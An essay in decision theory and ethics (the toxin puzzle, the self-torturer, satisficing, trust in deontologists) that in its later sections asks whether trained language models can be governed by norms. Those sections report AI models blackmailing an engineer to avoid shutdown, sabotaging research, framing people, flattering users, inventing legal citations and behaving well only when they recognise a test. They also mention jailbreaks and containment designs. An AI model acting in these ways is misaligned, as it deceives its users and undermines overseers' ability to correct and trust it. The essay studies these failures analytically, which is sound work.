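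Another objection would apply even if everyone could read everyone else's mind. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, Darwall distinguishes two steps in Gauthier's reasoning. Gauthier first argues that people should accept a theory telling them to keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will then make agreements with them. He then concludes that this theory is the correct theory of rational conduct. Derek Parfit rejected inferences like the second in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that his ravings afterwards are rational. Likewise, it could be rational to become someone who keeps agreements even if keeping a particular agreement is irrational.

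Gauthier replies that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are also rational. This claim is easier to test in a case with no second person to cheat.

### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such a case. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You win a million dollars if a reliable brain scanner shows, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink it the following afternoon. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

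Intending to drink is harder than it first looks, even though a day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, and if you plan to change your mind after midnight, you do not now intend to drink.

The billionaire's contract rules out binding yourself in advance, as Ulysses did. You can't promise someone who will never release you that you'll drink the toxin. Nor can you arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party or hiring a hitman to kill you. Any of these would give you a reason to drink, and so let you intend to. The contract also rules out hypnosis and arranging to forget the facts.

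Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, rather than commands people can give themselves at will. In his puzzle, you have excellent reasons to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He compares intending with believing, since nobody can believe something merely to win a prize. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, observes that most commentators have asked which intentions are rational, but that the puzzle also raises difficult questions about what intending is.

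In many ordinary agreements, too, one party benefits before doing their part. Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. You could help me today and I could help you tomorrow, but if I am about to move away and my reputation doesn't matter, I gain nothing by helping you once my corn is in. If you expect that tomorrow I will do whatever is best for me, you won't help me today, and we may both lose part of our harvest.

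### The self-torturer

Plans can also fail because each departure from them seems harmless. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can try out the settings and then either stay where he is or move up one, but he can never move back down. Each step up earns him $10,000, and he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings.

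Every week, moving up a setting seems better, because he gets $10,000 and can't detect any extra pain. At setting 1,000 he has ten million dollars and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to go back to 0. His preferences are circular. Quinn thinks the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he will prefer to go one step further when he gets there.

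The orthodox reply is that something is wrong with the preferences of Quinn's self-torturer. If he would give back ten million dollars to escape the pain of a thousand steps, and if money and pain can be measured on one scale, then the pain of the average step outweighs the $10,000 he earns from it. Some steps must therefore leave him worse off, even though he can't feel them. This argument seems good if an unnoticeable change can make someone's pain worse, but defenders of Quinn doubt that it can, since pain is something people feel.

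Others accept the man's preferences but deny that he must always act on them. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that each advance may satisfy his preferences better than staying put without always being what he ought to do. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) reports on a talk by Tenenbaum about a paper he wrote with Diana Raffman, which treats the case as one of vagueness. Roughly, the man wants money and also wants a life without much pain, and the second end has no precise boundary, so a thousand steps defeat it even though no single step does.

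White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, notes that the predicament is common, since people often do things whose effects are slight each time but serious in total. Smoking one more cigarette is an example.

### Which plans to keep

In both the toxin and torture device cases, a plan was worth making, but departing from it later looks better. Edward McClennen thinks that a rational person can simply carry out such a plan. His "sophisticated" choosers predict what they will want to do later and adopt only plans they expect to carry out, much as the earlier calculation treated Professor Procrastinate's laziness as a fact to plan around. His "resolute" choosers adopt the best plan and then carry it out because they adopted it. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* connects this idea with Gauthier's theory.

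McClennen mainly argues that resolute people do better by their own standards. A sophisticated farmer harvests his corn alone or pays a lawyer to draw up a contract. Two resolute farmers who trust each other can help with each other's harvest without paying that fee. McClennen thinks it would be odd if being rational regularly left people poorer than they needed to be.

The resolute drinker makes herself ill for nothing, since the money is already in the bank. She did well to be resolute at midnight, but that doesn't seem to give her a reason to drink in the afternoon. McClennen can correctly reply that someone who reasons like this could never have won the money, but the drinker has already won it when she decides whether to drink.

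Michael Bratman, who thinks of intentions as parts of larger plans, argues that creatures with limited time and attention need plans to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Plans could not do this if people constantly reopened them, so people have reason to keep them fairly stable. But a person acting at a particular time can affect only what comes afterwards. Bratman therefore proposes, roughly, that when nothing unexpected has happened, a person should resist the temptation to abandon a plan if they would later regret giving in and be glad to have held firm.

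On this test, you should not drink the toxin, because next week you will be pleased that you didn't. The self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 15 should stop there, because if he goes on he will probably end up in agony and wish he had stopped. Most people find these verdicts natural. A critic can object that the self-torturer might move to 16 and stop, and would then have no regrets. Bratman can answer that whatever tempted the man at 15 will tempt him again at 16. It is also unclear why later attitudes should have so much authority. For example, someone who abandons a plan in order to join a cult may be glad, years later, to have joined.

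In a 1994 article, Gauthier suggested a different test, based on whether carrying out the plan will leave you better off than if you had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because a country that threatens nuclear retaliation and is attacked anyway will be worse off if it retaliates than if it had made no threat. This was a substantial retreat from Gauthier's earlier view that carrying out such a threat could be rational.

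| View | When to keep to a plan | Drink the toxin? | Stop at the planned setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising at each moment | Only if it is still the best option | No | No |
| McClennen | When it was the best plan and being resolute made it possible | Yes | Yes |
| Gauthier (1994) | When keeping it beats never having made it | Yes | Yes |
| Bratman | When one would later regret giving it up | No | Yes |

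*Rational Powers in Action II* points out that all three alternatives to maximising at each moment make what is rational now depend partly on a plan adopted earlier. They therefore have trouble explaining why a self-torturer who never made a plan should also stop somewhere. Tenenbaum's own view handles this case better, because the man's rationality depends on what he does over the whole period and not on an earlier decision.

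Bratman's position seems the most plausible for the toxin puzzle, but it implies that a person who accepts his test, and knows that they accept it, cannot win the million dollars. Bratman therefore has to concede that some prizes are available only to people who are less than fully rational.

### Rule worship

J. J. C. Smart raised a similar complaint against rules in ethics. In "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" (1956), he criticises the view that an act is right if it follows a rule that has good results when people generally follow it. Smart agrees that if keeping a rule gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases, it is a very good rule of thumb for anyone who is in a hurry or might be biased. But he calls it superstitious "rule-worship" to follow the rule even after someone has worked out the consequences, fully trusts the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule would do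 more good this time.

In one of Smart's examples, a man on a desert island promises a dying companion that he will give the companion's gold to a jockey club. He is the only survivor, nobody else knows about the promise, and a hospital badly needs the money. Smart thinks he should give the gold to the hospital, since nobody's trust in promises will suffer.

Whether a person should break a rule when she thinks she has found an exception depends partly on how reliably she can recognise exceptions. If following the rule is best in all but 100 of 10,000 cases, a person who classifies cases correctly 95 per cent of the time will identify 95 exceptions but also mistake 495 ordinary cases for exceptions. She will therefore be right only about 16 per cent of the time when she thinks she has found an exception. If a mistaken breach does as much harm as a justified one does good, she should keep the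 rule even when she feels fairly sure that breaking it would be better.

This is a strong practical defence of firm rules, especially for people who stand to gain from finding an exception. But it does not answer Smart. The person in this example keeps the rule because her judgement is unreliable and she will probably do better by following it. Smart was asking about someone who knows that this is one of the 100 exceptions. For that person, the rule's usefulness in the other 9,900 cases is irrelevant.

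### Good enough

A different limit on optimising is to stop at an option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". He pointed out that people rarely have a complete list of options. They come across options one at a time, and looking for more takes effort.

Suppose you are selling a house, and that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale. Getting an offer costs 0.02. If you already have an offer of $a$, the average improvement from seeking one more is

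$$\int_a^1 (x - a)\,dx = \frac{(1 - a)^2}{2}$$

This equals 0.02 when $a = 0.8$, so the best rule is to accept any offer above 0.8. On average, the search takes five offers and costs 0.1, and the accepted offer is worth 0.9, which leaves 0.8. Taking the first offer would leave 0.48. Collecting twenty offers and choosing the best would leave only about 0.55, because the search would cost 0.4.

Once search has a cost, the best policy is to accept 0.81 even though a better offer may come next. Simon did not assume that sellers can work out this policy, since they seldom know how offers are distributed. He thought that people set a target, raise it if good options turn up easily, and lower it if they don't. That is a sensible way to cope with ignorance, and a convinced optimiser could recommend it.

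In the 1980s, Michael Slote defended the more radical view that a person may reasonably turn down a better option even when it has no drawbacks. In one of his examples, a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything asks only that he and his family be comfortable for the rest of their lives. The hero thinks greater wealth would be somewhat better, and he doesn't expect it to corrupt him or be a nuisance to look after, but he considers what he has asked for enough.

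Philip Pettit objected that someone who settles for comfort when he could have greater wealth has a reason for what he chooses but no reason for choosing it over the alternative. Comfort is good enough, but greater wealth is also good enough, and by his own account it is better. If he has something against greater wealth, such as a dislike of excess, then it isn't better for him overall, and he is choosing the best option.

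Slote can deny that a contented person has to explain why he doesn't want more. That seems right as a description of many sane people. They may be best described, though, as having an end that is already satisfied. If the hero wants comfort, and not as much wealth as possible, then extra money does nothing for that end. Tenenbaum thinks many ends are like this, since there are acceptable ways of achieving them but no best way. Pettit's objection is convincing against someone who really does judge the other option better and gives it up for nothing. (Someone choosing between incommensurable careers, where neither is better, is not giving up anything better.)

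### Whether people trust those who refuse

Gauthier's argument depends on other people noticing who is constrained and treating those people better. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) reports experiments that tested something close to this with moral dilemmas. American volunteers read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They also read answers supposedly given by other people. One person approved of pushing because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", while another refused because "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

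The volunteers then decided how much of a small sum, up to 30 cents in one version, to send to each of these people. The experimenters would multiply the amount sent, and the recipient could return some or none of it, so sending more showed more trust. In one later version, the dilemma has a switch that drops the stranger through a trapdoor, and in another the switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker.

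| Dilemma | Volunteers | Sent to the person who refused | Sent to the person who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverting the trolley | 122 | 53% | 59% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, and a version with 740 people again found a clear gap in trust for the footbridge but not for the diverted trolley. Everett and colleagues infer that people distrust those who are willing to use somebody as a means. Another dilemma supports this reading. A wounded soldier begs his commander not to leave him behind, because the enemy will torture him to death. Volunteers sent 64 per cent to a person who approved of killing him and 51 per cent to one who held that killing is just wrong. They seemed to care more about respect for the soldier's wishes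 than about strict rules.

FORRT's replication database entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists a successful 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) found a gap in the same direction. Participants invested an average of 6.89 tokens after seeing someone reject a sacrifice and 3.73 after seeing someone approve one, although the two groups had started at about the same level.

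In a larger experiment, reported in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) analysed answers from 930 people about gas leaking into a hospital ward, which a doctor could redirect towards a single soldier. People mostly trusted those who agreed with them. A majority favoured redirecting the gas, so overall they placed more trust in people who approved of the sacrifice. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed a pilot study that included the footbridge. Everett and colleagues had also looked for this effect, but volunteers who would themselves push the stranger usually trusted both people about equally. Agreement therefore probably explains part of the original result, but perhaps not all of it.

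It is also doubtful whether the trust is deserved. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) found that volunteers again sent more money to those who refused to use the trapdoor. But when 72 people had the chance to return money, those who had refused returned 33.2 per cent and those who had approved returned 34.4 per cent. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel likewise found that people's choices in a trolley problem predicted none of their other choices between ends and means. A cheat may therefore be able to gain trust just by saying that he would refuse to kill one person to save others.

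People may value predictability rather than constraint itself. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks Molly Crockett whether people like those who take a deontological position or those who are trustworthy. One answer comes from research described in Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021), in which people judged utilitarians no less moral than deontologists when both seemed equally predictable. If predictability is what people value, a maximiser whose aims and methods everyone understood might earn as much trust as someone who keeps to a rule.

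### When the payoff changes

Suppose that half the people in a town are constrained and recognition is four times as likely as exploitation. By Gauthier's condition, with the payoffs used earlier, people do better by keeping agreements. Then most of the honest people move away, and the constrained share falls to a tenth. The required ratio rises to 11, so being a person who keeps agreements is no longer advantageous, even with the few honest people who remain, although they have done nothing to lose their claim to honest treatment.

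The argument also leaves out anyone who has nothing to offer. Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual advantage does not cover animals, or people too severely disabled to contribute to cooperation. The hospital's two long-stay patients may be in a similar position. If they are too ill to complain, and no one else will find out, the hospital loses no trust by dropping them. Scanlon's test still protects them, because it depends on what they could reasonably reject, whether or not they can offer anything in return.

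Gauthier could reply that a constrained maximiser doesn't recalculate each time. She keeps her word as a matter of character, even on the last occasion, when she has nothing more to gain. She may well be governed by a norm in the sense defined earlier. Her disposition benefits her only because she would keep her word even when doing so brought her no benefit. That benefit can explain why she was wise to acquire the disposition.

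Suppose a farmer has brought in her corn with a neighbour's help, having agreed to help with his in return. She is moving away tomorrow, and a friend asks why she is staying to help him. She cannot say that helping benefits her, because it doesn't. If she says that it is generally to her advantage to be someone who keeps agreements, the friend can agree and point out that she has already had the benefit. If she says that she gave her word, she is relying on an external norm, which calculations of advantage have not shown to exist.

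## Whether an optimising machine can be governed by norms

The farmer who stays to help her neighbour keeps her word even when she has no advantage to gain from it. Sarma argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could never do the same. These programs write text one small piece (a "token") at a time, and Sarma claims that the way developers build them prevents any norm from governing them, however capable they become.

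One of Sarma's cases is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked the program whether the decisions were real, and it had answered that they were. Sarma thinks the program was producing the kind of text its training favoured, and so neither lied nor malfunctioned. The lawyers were wrong to treat its answer as testimony that the decisions existed.

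### Sarma's argument

Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. A norm can govern a system only if the system has some limits that it will not trade for any gain.
2. The system must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, and not merely because stopping scores higher.
3. Training by human feedback merges everything the trainers value into a single score.
4. A system that developers have trained in this way always continues to the output with the highest score.
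5. Such a system therefore has no limits that it will not trade, and it cannot stop in the required way. It is an instrument, not an agent.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose accuracy adds 100 to an answer's score and pleasing the user adds 10. If a false answer would please the user by 101 more, it scores higher. The example for the second premise is an aircraft in a storm with instruments that contradict each other. An autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings. A human pilot stops relying on them, which Sarma attributes to carrying on being impermissible, not to stopping having a higher expected value.

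Sarma adds that the alarm must make the pilot stop without reasoning, much as pain makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove. A system that had to work out "my processing is faulty, so I should halt" would be relying on the processing that might be faulty, and it would need a second monitor to check the first.

### Limits that give way

The first premise seems too strong. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to take an injured child to hospital, and breaking it doesn't show that promises mean nothing to her. Sarma holds that if a system's limit yields under enough pressure, it was only ever a heavily weighted preference. By that standard, the ban on killing does not govern anyone who would kill one person to save a city.

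Sarma could reply that an agent needs only a few absolute limits and can treat its other norms more flexibly. But it is doubtful that every decent person has even one absolute limit. More plausibly, whether a norm governs an agent depends on which considerations can override it. A witness who would lie to save a city, but not for money or to please the court, is surely governed by a norm of honesty. A system that would lie if doing so pleased the user enough is not, because the user's pleasure is the wrong kind of reason to lie.

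The regress behind the second premise shows that not every check can depend on a further check. Railton reached a similar conclusion about people, whose unease when someone stands too close needs no prior judgement. But that unease is a product of training, so the regress gives no reason to doubt that training could produce an alarm in a machine. Sarma says that an agent's alarm must be an integrated part of the agent, unlike a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its software hangs. That sounds right, so being able to interrupt a process is only part of what governance requires.

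### Being shaped by a score and pursuing one

The third and fourth premises depend on how the training works. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer and give each answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first network so that its answers score higher.

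A toy version has one question and two possible answers, an honest one that scores $R_h$ and a flattering one that scores $R_f$. The network gives the honest answer with probability $p$, which depends on an internal setting $\theta$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

The expected score is $pR_h + (1-p)R_f$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)(R_h - R_f)$$

Training moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected score. In Sarma's example, the honest answer scores 100 + 10 = 110 and the flattering one scores 111, so the slope is negative and training makes flattery more likely. The third premise is therefore true of this stage of training, which can only work by raising a single number.

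After training, $\theta$ stays fixed. When a user asks the question, the network computes $p$ from $\theta$ and the program draws one of the two answers, without using $R_h$ or $R_f$. If the developers decide the next day that flattery is worth nothing, the program will keep flattering users as often as before until somebody retrains it. An agent pursuing the developers' score would change its answer at once.

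So the fourth premise describes the training procedure, and Sarma applies it to what the procedure produces. There are cases in which a finished system does pursue a score. Some developers have a model write several answers and let a reward model pick the best. A network might also have learned to work out what its graders want and to aim at that. But one would have to examine the particular system to find out, because the mathematics of training does not settle it. (Many programs can be set to choose the most probable token every time. That is a maximum too, but of probability, and the most probable continuation may be a refusal.)

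Sarma does not count a trained refusal as stopping, since the refusal is one more output. But turning back is also one more thing a pilot can do, so whether a refusal counts as stopping depends on why it occurs. Sarma also takes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, as a sign that there was never a real limit. Jailbreaks show that many trained refusals are fragile, but Milgram's experiments suggest that many human refusals are fragile too.

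The gap also affects Sarma's answer to people who expect the capacity for being governed by norms to emerge as models grow, much as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid. Sarma replies that a system cannot both rank everything on one scale and have limits it will not trade away, and that no amount of growth can remove this contradiction. The reply works only if the trained model, and not just its training, ranks everything on one scale.

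### Whether lexical ordering hides a price

Someone might try to meet the first premise by giving accuracy lexical priority over user satisfaction. Sarma answers that this conceals an exchange rate, because the point at which the system stops improving accuracy and turns to satisfaction is the point at which accuracy becomes tradeable. The claim is easy to check with three answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Sum |
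|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| B | 99.5 | 11 | 110.5 |
| C | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

A system that maximises the sum picks C. A system with strict lexical priority picks A, and would still do so if C's satisfaction were a billion. Satisfaction only breaks ties in that system, so Sarma cannot find a turning point.

Engineers often loosen the rule, since exact ties are rare. Suppose the system first keeps every answer within one point of the best accuracy and then picks the most satisfying. It now picks B, giving up half a point of accuracy for one more unit of satisfaction. Sarma is right that the rule now has a threshold, but the threshold doesn't set a fixed rate of exchange between accuracy and satisfaction. No amount of satisfaction would make the system give up ten points of accuracy, whereas at a fixed rate of half a point per unit, twenty units would be enough.

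Sarma's related point about compromises is sounder. If a designer chooses one balance from a range in which more accuracy always means less satisfaction, the choice implies a rate of exchange between the two at that point, as the factory's limit on waste did. Lexical priority also has the problems with risk described earlier, and it is simple enough for a spreadsheet to apply.

### Human brains

In an appendix, Sarma considers the objection that the argument would also deny agency to people, because natural selection shaped human brains and they learn from reward throughout life. Sarma replies that people only sometimes optimise. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people do not decide how to act by estimating how many descendants they will have. They rely on mechanisms that evolution produced, including the ability to overrule an impulse, and these mechanisms work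 by their own rules.

That is a convincing account of people, but much of it also applies to a trained language model. Feedback shaped the network's settings, which now operate without it. If this difference between a process and its product preserves human agency, it also removes Sarma's reason for denying agency to the model. Sarma would say that people can override their impulses and that the network has no similar capacity. That may be true, but it is a claim about what the network contains, and nobody can infer it from the fact that a score guided the training.

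Some neuroscientists hold that the brain is always minimising a single quantity, roughly the error in its predictions. Sarma replies that the theory can fit any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, if one assumes suitable expectations, so it cannot show that people are merely optimisers. The same caution applies to machines. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that one can increasingly describe the choices of recent models as maximising a utility function, but the same is true of the planner who, out of duty, keeps every patient.

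Sarma also treats the typical faults of language models as evidence that they lack the capacity. The models flatter users, invent sources, and write out reasoning that did not lead to their conclusions. When people do these things, Sarma says they are failing to use a capacity they have. Only the argument about training supports this difference in treatment. Because that argument has a gap, it leaves open whether a norm could govern a language model, but the gap does not show that one does.

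### A separate module for norms

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, share some of Sarma's dissatisfaction. They describe a "flattening problem" in which current systems assess what is effective and what is permissible in one opaque procedure, so nobody can inspect or challenge the assessment of permissibility on its own. Their proposed design, GRACE, separates the two. A Moral Module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can be a language model, picks the most effective action of a permitted type, and a Guard blocks any action that is not of a permitted type. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case and gives a reason each time.

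Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow patients' explicit wishes, and the second takes priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The assistant must keep the patient's location private, so it can't call for help effectively and does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module then adds a rule requiring such reports and ranks it above privacy.

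Next, the assistant gets the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting the risk now takes priority over privacy, but no rule ranks it against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits either option and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module, which may base the choice on how serious the danger is and what best serves its therapeutic goal. In the example, that module proposes calling for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

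This design answers some of the worries about scores. The rules are ranked by priority and have no numerical weights, so a therapeutic benefit cannot justify breaking one just by being large. A stronger reason can still override a rule in a particular case, which seems closer to ordinary morality than Sarma's absolute limits. But the module responsible for effectiveness decides the cases where moral reasons conflict most, which is disturbing. A designer could have the system ask a person, if there is time, whenever the rules do not settle a case.

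Jahn and colleagues call their design "containment" and do not claim that a contained system is a moral agent. The Decision-Making Module on its own resembles the chess program that generates only legal moves. The system as a whole does better on the earlier tests of governance, since it keeps to a limit even when that hinders its goal, applies its rules to new patients, and revises them when someone supplies a reason. But the Advisor, not the system, noticed the mistake and knew why it mattered. If a careless Advisor told the system never to report a risk when the patient owes money, the Moral Module would have no grounds of its own to reject the rule. Jahn and colleagues would in principle let the contained agent contest a rule, but the Advisor would have the final say.

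As they describe it, the system is contained, and the norms govern the Advisor. Sarma says much the same, and takes the need for a separate module as proof that the optimising part cannot govern itself. But in replying to another objection, Sarma allows that a non-optimising part might give a mixed system real limits, which seems the better view. When we judge whether norms govern a human planner, we don't ask whether they govern the part of the planner's brain that adds up waiting times. Similarly, if the Moral Module could tell good reasons from bad ones, it would be odd to deny that norms governed the whole system just because another part looked for effective means.

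Containment also depends on the people who carry it out. Sarma warns that reviewers given quotas and little time by their organisations stop judging whether an output is right and start checking whether it looks right. An Advisor working under those conditions would also be optimising.

### Norms in place of preferences

Much research on "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, assumes that the standard for a machine is what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) divides this assumption into four claims and disputes all of them. The first is that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences. The second is that acting rationally means maximising expected utility. The third is that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system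 serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often assume that the probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility $U(c)$:

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta U(c)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a woman chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten and $\beta = 1$, then tea's utility is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so her choices would fit equally well if she preferred coffee but tended to choose what she liked less. Nobody would believe this of her, but only because of what we know about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such readings.

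They argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, since it can leave some options unranked, as Dana did. They also argue that maximising expected utility is not enough to make an agent rational, since expected utility theory does not say which preferences are acceptable. Preferences also change and depend on context. A man who wants a chatbot to praise his business plan today may wish next year that it had warned him.

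Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the norms of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A good assistant would warn the man about his plan. The standard for judging the machine is then an external norm rather than a measure of satisfaction. This change does not by itself make the norm govern the machine, because developers could still train it on a score for how well its answers fit the role.

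Smart and colleagues seem to describe the field accurately. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent never define values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent rely on maximising utility. They collected the papers by following citations to four influential ones, most of which are about training models on human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how dominant that approach is. A method can also maximise a score during training without assuming that people, or the finished model, maximise anything.

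In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to institutions and to values that developers write down in ordinary language. A preference ranking can't record whether somebody puts career before family out of ambition or under social pressure. Written principles can state reasons, but they are open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining only the ideas. Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value" that would represent how values relate to each other and what justifies them, though they admit these are still mostly theoretical.

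A bare slogan settles little. More structure would help people find and correct errors, as it does in GRACE. But however a norm is represented, someone or something still has to judge whether it applies, for example whether a message expresses a foreseeable risk of harm. How well a model can learn from written values that come with explanations is also an empirical question.

### The developers' written rules

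*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its models to have. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the document is meant to teach Claude how to think and not just what to do. The constitution sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, which Claude is not supposed to weigh against anything else, but it leaves most other matters to Claude’s judgement.

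OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's models are supposed to serve what people value, and usually to treat people's instructions as the best guide to this, but only within firm boundaries the company sets. OpenAI relies on judgement because instructions do not cover every case.

In their documents, both companies ask for something like the planner who first rules out dropping a patient and then looks for the shortest wait. But a written "never" affects a machine only through training, which makes some outputs less likely, or through a separate filter, which is a form of containment. Sarma argues that when developers turn written principles into feedback, a model learns only that breaking a principle lowers its expected reward.

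That description leaves out a large part of the training. Anthropic uses the constitution in supervised learning as well as in reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce sample text. Training still improves a single number, but that number measures how badly the model predicts the next token of the sample and does not include a value for honesty. If the sample shows someone refusing a bribe of any size, a model that predicts it well has learned to continue the text with a refusal. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has learned anything more general.

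### Training with reasons

In earlier tests, AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

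| Additional training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of refusals in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas that also discuss the ethics | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so they resemble the test much less than the refusals do. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material. The model trained on them also did best on a broader set of automated audits, whereas training on test-like cases improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. The later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test,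 but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

This is what we would expect if explanations help a model extend a norm to new cases. Other explanations are possible, because the advice had also been carefully edited. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work. "Reasoning" here means the explanation the model wrote for the user, since they had switched off its separate reasoning before the answer.

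Two of their other results fit less well with the idea that the model had accepted the norms. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Someone who had accepted a norm of honesty would not become less honest when called by the wrong name. These results look more like knowledge of how a character called Claude should behave, although the same researchers found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better.

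Later reports from Anthropic give mixed evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These findings are compatible, because reducing a fault researchers can already measure is easier than giving a model a character that holds in every context.

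### What behaviour can show

A model that commits blackmail in a fifth of trials is not reliably governed by a norm against it. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model might refuse to blackmail for many reasons. One is that it has learned to recognise such tests, in which case it would be refusing because it is being tested, like the manager who keeps every patient because an inspector is due.

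A model's written account of its reasons is less informative than it used to be. Lindsey reports growing concern that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore also examine activity inside the network. If a refusal disappeared when they suppressed the model's representation of being tested, that would be good evidence of mere conformity. If the refusal depended instead on a representation of harm to the victim, that would support governance by norms but not prove it, since a mechanism can respond to harm without treating it as a reason.

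Sarma concludes that outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity for governance, but never that a system has this capacity. That is too pessimistic if "establish" means giving good evidence, because people also have to judge each other from the outside. One could test a language model by putting it in the hospital planner's place. The tester could tell it that a patient no longer wants the bed, and see whether it takes that patient off the list. The tester could also offer it a much shorter average wait for dropping somebody, with no hint of a test, and then repeat both trials after giving the model a different name.

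A model that did well in all these variations would have behaved as a good human planner does, but an observer would have less reason to trust it than the planner in the next case. She knows from her own experience that a person can keep a patient on the list because the hospital owes him treatment, and other people are built and brought up much as she was. She has no such background with a language model, and its explanation for keeping the patient may be a sentence its developers trained it to write.
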